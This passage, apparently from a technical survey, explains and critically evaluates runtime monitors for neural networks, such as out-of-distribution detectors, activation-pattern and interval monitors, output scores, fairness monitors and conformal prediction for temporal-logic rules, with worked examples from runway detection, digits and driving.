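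To see how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which data set each image came from. They paired each of three ordinary image sets with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new classes, three with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial examples. Using two networks for each pairing gave 54 cases.

The perfect detector did best on new classes, because a network trained only on cats and dogs always misclassifies a frog. The detector therefore raised no false alarms, but in at least half of these cases it missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, all on familiar images. It did worse on altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

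These figures probably overstate the benefit of OOD detection, because unfamiliar images are far more common in such experiments than in most applications. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3 per cent of familiar images and on every image of a new class. On 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 10,630 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 94 per cent of them. If only 100 of 10,000 images in an application are of a new class, the network makes about 724 errors, and the same detector catches 100 of them, or 14 per cent.

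Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the grading criterion. The monitor that caught the largest share of errors did not stand out when graded on recognising unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), data. A developer who chooses a monitor by its score on an OOD benchmark may therefore pick the wrong one.

They recommend grading monitors on errors instead, which they say is easy because researchers have labelled data. That is true in a laboratory, but a monitor's measured success then depends on whether the labelled data resemble the inputs the network receives in use. Runtime verification was supposed to avoid this sampling problem.

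### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each type on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The operational design domain includes a "landing cone", a set of ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
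| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The domain also requires clear daylight, good weather and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings.

The images came from LARD, a public data set of runway images. The team kept only the 7,868 of its 12,212 synthetic training images that were inside the cone. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 of these, covering 22 runways, and used the other 1,458, covering five other runways, for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, including some images from outside the cone.

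The design-domain monitor checked position and attitude against the cone, but it couldn't check the weather because the data set didn't record it. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and raised an alarm if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The model-scope monitor raised an alarm when values from the network's last layer before the output fell outside the ranges it had recorded for correct detections.

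An output counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it. A box matched if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the total area the two boxes covered, rather than the usual 50 per cent.

The team used three metrics, each a share of all images. Safety gain is the share where the network was wrong and the monitor raised an alarm. Residual hazard is the share where the network was wrong and the monitor raised no alarm. Availability cost is the share where the network was right but the monitor raised an alarm. The last column below follows from the first and third.

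| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of alarms that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Design domain + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Design domain + model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| OOD + model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
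| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images, so about 20 per cent of alarms raised at random would have coincided with an error. The design-domain and OOD monitors did only slightly better than that. The model-scope monitor did clearly better, but it still missed four errors in five.

The design-domain monitor enforced the conditions of use, as it was meant to. But the network was wrong on 22 per cent of images outside the cone and 20 per cent inside it, so the monitor's output gives almost no information about whether the network has located the runway correctly. An airline would still have good reason not to use the network outside the cone, since nobody has argued that it is safe there.

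Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because their combined gains come close to the sum of the separate ones. That is weaker evidence than it looks. Separately, the monitors caught 23, 20 and 20 per cent of the errors. Three monitors with these rates and nothing to do with each other would together catch

$$1 - 0.77 \times 0.80 \times 0.80 \approx 51\%,$$

and the actual figure was 48 per cent. The result is consistent with each type of monitor catching its own kind of error, but also with three monitors that raise alarms more or less at random.

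In a second experiment, the team corrupted the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three levels of severity. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the design-domain monitor had nothing to detect. These are four of the 15 results:

| Corruption | Network wrong | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | Model scope: safety gain | Model scope: availability cost |
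|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, mild | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Noise, mild | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Noise, strong | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The OOD monitor caught every error on noisy images because it rejected almost every noisy image, including the two thirds of mildly noisy images that the network got right. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such corruption is rare. With medium frosted blur, the monitor missed most of the errors, presumably because the blur changed its four measurements less. The model-scope monitor, which had the best alarms on clean images, caught only about one error in 17 under strong noise. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs to be used in safety-critical systems.

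### When a monitor can learn what is unfamiliar

Four image statistics make a crude OOD monitor. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues examined how much better any such monitor could get, and they extended the results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

In their set-up, a learning algorithm receives samples from the familiar distribution only. In use, an unknown share $\alpha$ of the inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution. If $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ is the error rate of a rule $h$ on familiar inputs and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ its error rate on unfamiliar ones, its overall risk is

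$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

OOD detection is learnable for a collection of distribution pairs if some algorithm, given enough samples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible risk for every pair in the collection.

If the two distributions can overlap, this is impossible. Suppose one region contains 20 per cent of the familiar inputs and 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, accepting everything in the region adds $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$ to the risk and rejecting it adds $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, so the best rule accepts. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the best rule rejects. The training samples are the same in both cases because they contain no unfamiliar inputs, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both. The proof depends on $\alpha$ being unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of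 Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the algorithm knows $\alpha$ beforehand.

Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, detection by monitors built from fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $10^{1888}$ possible small greyscale images, so a guarantee that holds given enough samples may be of no practical use.

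Garov and Chaudhuri disproved a conjecture from the earlier work by showing that detection can remain impossible without overlap even when the algorithm may take as many samples as it likes before it stops. The reason is that infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite set of samples. If a thousand photographs of cats include no hairless cat, they can't show whether hairless cats are a rare part of the familiar distribution or outside it. Garov and Chaudhuri then worked out which further assumptions help:

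| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable? | Number of samples fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A minimum distance $\tau$ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | yes | if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| One distribution's density changes only gradually | yes | if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| Familiar inputs form a convex set (no dents or holes) | not in two or more dimensions | no |
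| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | yes | no |

If every unfamiliar input is more than $\tau$ away from every familiar one, a monitor that accepts only inputs within $\tau$ of a training sample never accepts an unfamiliar input. With more samples, the accepted region grows to cover nearly all familiar inputs. But in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If ten values cover the range of one pixel, covering every combination of values for 784 pixels takes $10^{784}$ points.

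Real images occupy a tiny part of that space, and these theorems concern the worst pair in a collection, so they don't show that a particular monitor will fail. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, as pictures of clothing differ from handwritten digits. Slightly foggy runways wouldn't meet that condition. They conclude that, in practice, nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Even a detector that did would miss the network's errors on familiar inputs.

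### Detecting deliberate alterations

Adversarial examples are a harder case, because an attacker can design the alteration to evade the monitor as well as fool the network. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered image and classifying it correctly are closely linked, though many researchers had assumed that detection would be much easier.

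A network with a detector is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects the altered image. Tramèr showed how to turn any such system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. If the original system accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct and the new classifier uses it. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the new classifier searches for any image $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the system accepts, and uses the label of $x'$. At least one such image exists, namely $x$ itself. And whichever one the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

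$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

so the system must have labelled it correctly. A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$.

Tramèr used the result to check published claims. One detector supposedly kept 75 per cent accuracy on small colour photographs against alterations of size 2.9. If that were true, there would be a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy at size 1.45, but the best one at the time reached 30 per cent. The claims for 12 of the 14 published detectors he checked implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not attackers who adapt to the detector, and other researchers later broke many of them.

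The theorem doesn't prove that detection is impossible. Because the search for $x'$ is far too slow to run in practice, a fast detector could exist without a fast classifier of equal strength. Tramèr doubts that this possibility matters much, since a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does, and his construction needs no extra data. The proof doesn't cover stickers or patches placed in a scene, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. It also doesn't apply to a monitor that only needs to catch known, fixed attacks.

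Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite Tramèr's work as a reason to doubt the reported accuracy of many such detectors. Their heart-disease system still relies on one, though not one of the 14.

### Requirements that concern many executions

If a bank's network turns down one applicant from a minority group, the refusal alone can't show that the network is unfair. Demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, requires groups $A$ and $B$ to have the same acceptance rate:

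$$P(\text{accept} \mid A) = P(\text{accept} \mid B).$$

An acceptance rate can't be calculated from a single execution, but some definitions of fairness can be checked for one person. For example, the heart-disease system's outputs must not depend on attributes such as race, so a monitor could change the recorded race, run the network again and compare the answers. This check fails when the attribute isn't an input, even though the network can still be biased. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite credit-scoring systems that learned biases about race and gender from data that contained neither.

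*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors for group definitions of fairness that update an estimate of the system's bias after every event. Each estimate has an error bound that tightens as events accumulate. The method treats the system as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state.

How long such a monitor needs depends mostly on the smaller group. If both acceptance rates are near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between them is about

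$$0.98\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}}.$$

If group $B$ makes up 2 per cent of applicants, reducing this margin to 5 percentage points takes about 19,600 applicants, including 392 from $B$. A monitor that reports after every decision needs even more, because a large difference could appear by chance in any of thousands of reports. Henzinger and colleagues offer one type of bound that holds at all times simultaneously and a weaker type that holds only for any one time considered alone.

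A monitor that estimates bias over the whole run so far reacts slowly to change. Suppose a network treats two equally large groups alike for 100,000 decisions and then, after an update, favours one by 20 percentage points for the next 1,000. The estimated difference rises to only 0.2 points, well inside its margin of error. A monitor that used only the last 1,000 decisions would estimate about 20 points, give or take 6. But its margin would never fall below 6 points, so it could not reliably detect a lasting bias of 3 points. An operator who wants to detect both sudden changes and small, lasting biases needs a short window and a long one.

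Guérin and colleagues suggest a similar step for unfamiliar inputs. Their least ambiguous definition calls a set of images out-of-distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a limit the user chooses. Under this definition, a single image can't be out-of-distribution, and measuring accuracy on the set requires labels.

### Requirements without a monitor

In their survey of published monitors, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues list 26 combinations of data type and requirement. They mark 11 of them, one only in part, as lacking a suitable monitor:

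| Requirement | Data types without a suitable monitor |
|---|---|
| Privacy | text, audio, signals |
| Respect for intellectual property | images and video, text, audio |
| Robustness | text, audio |
| Explanations that do not mislead | text, tables |
| Fairness | images and video (in part) |

Every data type has at least one monitor for correctness, usually one that detects unfamiliar data. The survey is slightly inconsistent, because it lists no monitor for a language model's tendency to agree with leading questions, but the plan for the heart-disease system includes one.

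Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no method for detecting when a network is right more often for one group than for another. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) and *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) had already described fairness monitors. The framework that Henzinger and colleagues published in July 2025 covers equal opportunity, which compares how often the network accepts qualified members of each group. This fills at least part of the gap, but the monitor has to know who was qualified. A bank can know this only for the people it lent to, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

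Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest avoiding labels by comparing how often a detector of unfamiliar data raises an alarm for each group. This might have exposed the skin-cancer networks' failures on underrepresented skin tones, but it would not reveal that a network performs worse for a group whose images look familiar to the detector.

A developer who invents a criterion for one of the empty combinations also has to show that it works, using examples where the requirement is met and examples where it is violated. For fairness, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues propose publishing data sets together with two versions of a network, one that meets the requirement and one that does not. For explanations, they think it is necessary to ask the people who will use the explanations.

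## How test criteria are built for a running network

Some published monitors for neural networks compare neuron activity with a record from the training data. Others reduce the output or the activations to a score, and still others check the outputs against a written rule.

### Patterns of active neurons

Writing 1 for each active neuron (one with a positive output) and 0 for each inactive one turns the state of a layer into a string of bits. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed a monitor that raises an alarm when this string is unlike those the training data produced. It works as follows:

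1. Developers run the trained network on its training data again and keep only the inputs it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, they store the patterns that these inputs produce in one layer near the output.
3. They add every pattern within a Hamming distance $\gamma$ of a stored one, meaning that it differs in at most $\gamma$ positions.
4. In use, the monitor looks up the live input's pattern in the set for the class the network has just predicted. If the pattern is missing, it raises an alarm.

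Suppose the stored patterns for "car" are 1100 and 1110, and $\gamma$ is 1. The pattern 1010 passes because it differs from 1110 only in the second position. The pattern 0011 differs from 1110 in three positions and from 1100 in all four, so it raises an alarm. Allowing one difference increases the number of accepted patterns from 2 to 8, out of 16 possible patterns. The effect is far smaller in a layer of 40 neurons, where even $\gamma = 2$ adds at most 820 patterns for each stored one, out of about $10^{12}$.

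Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compressed graph in which a lookup takes at most one step per neuron. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for wider layers the monitor checks only the neurons with the most influence on the class score. A 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a newer version that stores the patterns as plain arrays and compares them in parallel on graphics processors.

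The choice of $\gamma$ determines how useful the monitor is. The results below are for handwritten digits, where the network was wrong 1.19 per cent of the time. The last column is derived from the other figures.

| $\gamma$ | Digits that raised an alarm | Alarms that were errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

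With a larger $\gamma$, each alarm is more trustworthy, but the monitor misses more errors. At $\gamma = 2$, it raised no alarm on 99.4 per cent of digits and missed about five in six errors.

The results look better in a second test, on traffic signs, where the network had misclassified the image in 54.54 per cent of the alarms at $\gamma = 3$. But this monitor covered only the stop sign, and the published percentages all fit a set of 240 images, which would mean 6 errors among 11 alarms.

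Cheng and colleagues stress that when the monitor raises an alarm, it is certain that no correctly classified training input of that class produced a similar pattern. They expect this certainty to make the monitor easier to certify than one based on statistics. But an alarm does not mean that the network has made an error. At $\gamma = 2$, 68 per cent of the alarms were for digits the network had classified correctly.

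### Intervals and Gaussian ranges

An interval monitor takes the size of activations into account, unlike an on-off pattern, which treats 0.01 and 50 as the same. It stores each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, usually adds a small margin, and raises an alarm if any neuron's activation falls outside its range. Boundary coverage uses the same ranges, but the tester looks for inputs that push activations outside them.

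Together, the intervals form a box with one dimension per neuron, and much of the box may be empty. If the training inputs give two neurons the activations (0, 0), (1, 1), (8, 8) and (9, 9), the box runs from 0 to 9 in both dimensions and accepts (1, 8), which is far from all four points. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (2019) therefore uses separate boxes for each class, built from correctly classified training data. It also sorts each class's activations into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, according to Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*. In the example, one box from 0 to 1 in both dimensions and another from 8 to 9 would exclude (1, 8).

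*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) uses boxes because a monitor has to store and search them efficiently, although polyhedra and other slanted shapes could fit the data more tightly.

A single unusual training image can stretch an interval. Hashemi and colleagues avoid this by calculating each neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each class and using the range from $\mu - 2\sigma$ to $\mu + 2\sigma$. If the activations follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, about 95 per cent of them lie in this range. The monitor counts the neurons that are in range and raises an alarm when there are too few. It allows some neurons to be out of range because, if a layer has 40 independent neurons, all of them are in range for only $0.95^{40} \approx 13$ per cent of familiar inputs.

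To test this, they trained a network on some of the ten digits and treated the rest as unfamiliar. Monitoring the fifth of eight layers detected 44.6 per cent of the unfamiliar digits, and monitoring the eighth detected 73.5 per cent. Monitoring layers five to eight together detected 80.0 per cent, but it raised the share of alarms that were false from 6.4 per cent with the eighth layer alone to 9.8 per cent. With false alarms at a similar level, the method mostly matched or outperformed the boxes. Hashemi and colleagues still found that both monitors sometimes had detection rates too low, or false alarm rates too high, for industrial use.

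The activations of real neurons are only approximately normally distributed. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but gives a weaker guarantee. It puts at least 89 per cent of values within three standard deviations of the mean, compared with 99.7 per cent for a normal distribution. *RangeAD* (2026) instead sets the borders at quantiles, for instance to exclude the most extreme 1 per cent of training activations, and uses the number of neurons outside their borders as a score.

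### Tolerating small disturbances

Activation monitors can raise false alarms over trivial changes. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) tested them on a laboratory race track and found that slight variations, such as in daylight, could cause false alarms on around 1 per cent of images. He considered this rate unacceptable for autonomous driving.

His solution is to store every activation that a small disturbance of a training input could cause. Take a neuron that computes $\max(0,\,2x_1 - x_2)$ and a training input $(1,\ 0.5)$, which gives an activation of 1.5. If a disturbance can change each value by up to $\Delta = 0.1$, then

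$$2(0.9) - 0.6 = 1.2 \;\le\; 2x_1 - x_2 \;\le\; 2(1.1) - 0.4 = 1.8,$$

so an interval monitor stores the range from 1.2 to 1.8 instead of the single value 1.5. An on-off monitor with a threshold of 1.4 accepts both 0 and 1 for this neuron, because the disturbance could put it on either side. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives bounds for the whole network. Cheng also describes a version with two bits per neuron, which records which of four intervals the activation falls in.

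The resulting monitor provably never raises an alarm for an input that differs from some training input by at most $\Delta$ in every value. On the race track, the change reduced false alarms from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent. At ten images a second, that is one every 80 seconds on average instead of every 16. Cheng reports that the monitor detected departures such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but he gives no figures. He also found that some monitors with no false alarms raised very few alarms at all.

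A drawback of the guarantee is that the monitor has to accept a training image that an attacker has altered by no more than $\Delta$ per pixel, even when the network misclassifies it.

### Checking the assumption behind a proof

Interval monitors have another use, in which an alarm has a much more exact meaning. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined an Audi network that suggests a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. They wanted to prove before use that the network would never suggest steering far left when the road bends right.

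Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a formula over pixels, so Cheng and colleagues trained a small additional network to recognise right-hand bends from the main network's neurons near the output. The proof then has to cover only the last few layers. It also needs a starting range for those neurons, because if they could take any value, the prover would find failures that no real road image could cause. Cheng and colleagues used the range seen on the training data. If one neuron's values there ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes that it stays within that range, and a monitor checks this assumption while the car drives.

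A made-up example shows how the two parts fit together. Let the steering output be $s = 2n_1 - n_2$, where negative values mean left and anything below −1 is "far left". If the training data give $-0.1 \le n_1 \le 0.6$ and $0 \le n_2 \le 0.5$, then

$$-0.7 \le s \le 1.2.$$

The network therefore cannot steer far left while both neurons stay in range. If a live image gives $n_1 = -0.3$, the output could be as low as −1.1, and the monitor raises an alarm because the proof doesn't cover that image. The same ranges don't rule out $s = 0$, which is straight ahead.

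The results for the real network were similar. Assuming that the condition checked by the monitor holds, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network would not output a far-left steering direction on a right-hand bend. They could not prove the same for a straight-ahead direction, and suspected that the network itself was the main reason. Plain boxes were often too large for a proof, so in some cases they also recorded the range of differences between the values of neighbouring neurons.

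The additional network is the weak point, because the interval monitor doesn't check whether that network recognises bends correctly. If the network overlooks a right-hand bend, the proof doesn't apply, but the monitor raises no alarm. Cheng and colleagues therefore reduce the guarantee by the probability of such a miss. For some properties, such as traffic in the next lane, the additional network did little better than chance, probably because the main network had discarded information not needed for steering.

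### Scores from the output

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score $z_i$, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the largest of these numbers, the maximum softmax probability, is below a threshold. Another uses the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The energy score uses the logits directly:

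$$E = -\ln \sum_i e^{z_i}.$$

The monitor treats strongly negative energy as a sign of a familiar input. For logits of (5, 0, 0), the exponentials sum to $148.4 + 1 + 1 = 150.4$, so the energy is $-\ln 150.4 \approx -5.01$. For (1, 0, 0), the energy is $-\ln 4.72 \approx -1.55$.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.987 | 0.08 | −5.01 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.98 | −1.55 |
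| (15, 10, 10) | 0.987 | 0.08 | −15.01 |

Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities and the entropy unchanged but lowers the energy by 10. The energy score therefore reflects the overall strength of the logits, which softmax discards. This helps only if unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker logits, and that is not guaranteed.

The network's overconfidence affects all of these scores, as in the earlier experiment where a network classified pictures of clothing as digits. A method called ODIN is meant to reduce this overconfidence by dividing the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. With $T = 3$, the maximum probability for (5, 0, 0) falls from 0.987 to 0.73, and for (1, 0, 0) from 0.576 to 0.41. Cheng and colleagues used this temperature with a threshold of 0.6 and filtered out a large part of the clothing pictures without hurting performance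 on digits. They warn against relying on such a test, because clothing was the only unfamiliar data they used.

ODIN then changes the input slightly in the direction that increases the top score, the reverse of an adversarial attack. This should raise the score more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. The step makes ODIN slower than the other scores, since it has to calculate a gradient and run the network again.

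### Distances from the training data

A monitor can also measure how far an input's activations are from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how neurons vary together. For activations $a$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$M = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}.$$

Suppose two neurons each have a mean activation of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. Activations of (2, 2) have a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1 from the mean, while (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9. A monitor that checks each neuron separately against a range from −2 to 2 would accept both.

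The Mahalanobis distance works best when the activations form a single oval cloud. The nearest-neighbour distance can be used with a cloud of any shape. The monitor stores the activations of the training inputs, often scaled to length 1, and measures the distance from a live input's activations to the $k$-th closest of them. If the stored points are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), a live point at (0.6, 0.8) is 0.89, 0.28 and 0.63 away from them, so its score for $k = 2$ is 0.63. A live point at (−1, 0) would score 1.90.

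This flexibility takes memory. Storing 2,000 activations for each of a million training images takes 8 gigabytes at four bytes per activation, and the monitor has to search this data for every input. Developers can store a sample instead, but that may leave out rare examples that would have matched an unusual input.

### Predicting the loss

Every score and distance described so far needs a threshold. In *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) found that the best threshold for one type and severity of distribution shift is not necessarily the best for another. Instead of sorting inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, they propose predicting the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is.

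Developers build a loss predictor by altering labelled images, recording an unfamiliarity score and the actual loss for each, and fitting a simple formula that relates the two. If scores of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to average losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the formula predicts a loss of 0.25 for a live image that scores 2.5. The operator still has to set a limit, but can base it on the task, such as how accurately the network must outline a polyp.

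Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues fitted their formula to artificially altered images and tested it on images with natural shifts. On a polyp benchmark, the predicted loss was off by 5 per cent on average. This corresponds to an average error of 0.03 in the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is promising for what they describe as a feasibility study, though the errors on a few images could be much larger than the average. The formula could also fail if a shift affects the score and the loss differently from the alterations used to fit it.

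### Checking for robustness around a live input

A monitor can also test whether a small change to the live input would alter the output. Before release, developers can prove this local robustness only for inputs they already have.

For example, a classifier might give class A the score $3x_1 - x_2$ and class B the score $x_1 + x_2$. For the input $(1,\ 0.5)$, A leads by $2x_1 - 2x_2 = 1$. If each input value can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the lead can shrink by at most $4\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the lead stays at 0.6 or more, so the monitor accepts the output. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it could fall to −0.2, so the monitor raises an alarm.

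In a deep network, the monitor can calculate bounds layer by layer, as Cheng's robust monitor does for training inputs. This takes roughly as long as running the network twice. The bounds may be so wide that the monitor raises alarms for outputs that no small change could alter, but more exact methods can be far too slow for live use. The main weakness is that an answer can be both stable and wrong. A network that mistakes a coat for the digit 8 may make the same mistake on every slightly altered picture of that coat.

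### How well the detectors do

Most published results concern telling two data sets apart. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) turned neuron coverage into a runtime score in *Neuron Activation Coverage*. The score uses each neuron's output and its influence on the network's decision, and they reported that it beat 21 earlier methods on three standard image benchmarks. Finding errors among familiar images is harder, because the right and wrong answers come from the same kind of data.

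Results on that harder task can vary widely between training runs. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan J (2026) trained a detector to find a network's errors on small colour photographs. The detector's AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct output. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent. Three training runs that differed only in their random starting point scored 90.9, 50.0 and 96.2 per cent.

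That paper's comparison with older methods is hard to believe. It reports an AUROC of 50.5 per cent for the maximum softmax probability, which would mean that confidence is almost unrelated to errors. Yet low confidence was a good guide to errors when Guerriero and colleagues used it to choose which digits to label. The Mahalanobis distance gets 32.7 per cent, and reversing its scores would raise this to 67.3, which points to a fault in the set-up.

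The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues is better evidence. Its model-scope monitor was an interval monitor, and it missed most of the network's errors. These results don't support relying on an activation monitor alone where a missed error could injure someone.

### Rules that outputs should obey

In conventional programs, programmers write assertions, short checks that stop the program if something impossible has happened. A model assertion applies the idea to a network's outputs. One example is that an object should not vanish for a single frame of video. If $d_t$ means that the network detects a particular pedestrian in frame $t$, the rule is

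$$d_{t-1} \wedge d_{t+1} \rightarrow d_t.$$

| Detections in five frames | Verdict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, yes, yes | alarm | the network missed the pedestrian once |
| yes, yes, no, no, yes | acceptable | the gap is too long for this rule |
| no, no, no, no, no | acceptable | nobody is there, or the network missed the person throughout |

The monitor needs neither training data nor access to the network's neurons. It can check a frame's output only after the next frame arrives, by which time a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h with a camera recording ten frames a second has moved about 3 metres. It also needs a tracker to decide whether detections in different frames belong to the same person, and the tracker can be wrong. A pedestrian hidden behind a post for one frame causes a false alarm. The biggest gap, shown in the table's last row, is that the monitor misses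 a mistake the network makes in every frame, because the outputs are consistent with each other.

Cheng and colleagues describe two further monitors. PerceMon checks rules in a temporal logic that can refer to the positions, classes and confidence of detected objects, but it slows sharply as the number of objects in a frame increases. The other monitor divides the image into regions and records the sizes and locations of labelled objects in the training data. It raises an alarm when the network reports an object whose size or location does not appear in the training data for that region. This can catch an absurd detection even if it persists for many frames, but the monitor again depends on the training data.

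### Predicting whether a rule will be broken

An alarm that sounds after an aircraft has flown too low may come too late. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) combines a temporal-logic rule with a prediction of what will happen next. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express whether a system obeys a rule and by what margin. In the paper's simulation of an F-16 fighter, the rule was that the altitude must stay at or above 750 metres for the next two seconds. The margin $\rho$ is the lowest altitude in those two seconds minus 750 metres.

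A small neural network predicts the coming altitudes, which gives a predicted margin $\hat\rho$. To find out how far to trust it, they used conformal prediction, a way of turning past prediction errors into a bound on future ones. For each of $n$ recorded flights, they calculated how much too optimistic the prediction had been:

$$R_i = \hat\rho_i - \rho_i.$$

They then sorted these values and chose as the bound $C$ the $p$-th smallest, with

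$$p = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate. With 5,680 flights and $\delta = 0.05$, $p$ is 5,397. If a new flight comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it is at most $C$ with a probability of at least 95 per cent. If $C$ were 40 metres, the monitor would accept a predicted minimum altitude of 800 metres, a margin of 50, but not one of 780.

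On 100 test flights, the error stayed within the bound 96 times, close to the guaranteed rate of 95%. In a driving simulator, where the rule limited how far a car could stray from the centre of its lane, the error stayed within the bound in 95 of 100 drives for each of two steering controllers. Only one of those 200 drives broke the rule after the monitor had accepted it.

The guarantee is an average over all flights, so it can be weaker for some kinds of flight. If 90 per cent of flights are calm and stay within the bound 99 per cent of the time, the remaining 10 per cent can be turbulent and stay within it only 59 per cent of the time. Flights that the monitor accepts and that then break the rule make up at most 5 per cent of all flights, but their share of accepted flights can be higher. If the monitor accepted only one flight in ten, up to half of the accepted flights could break the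 rule.

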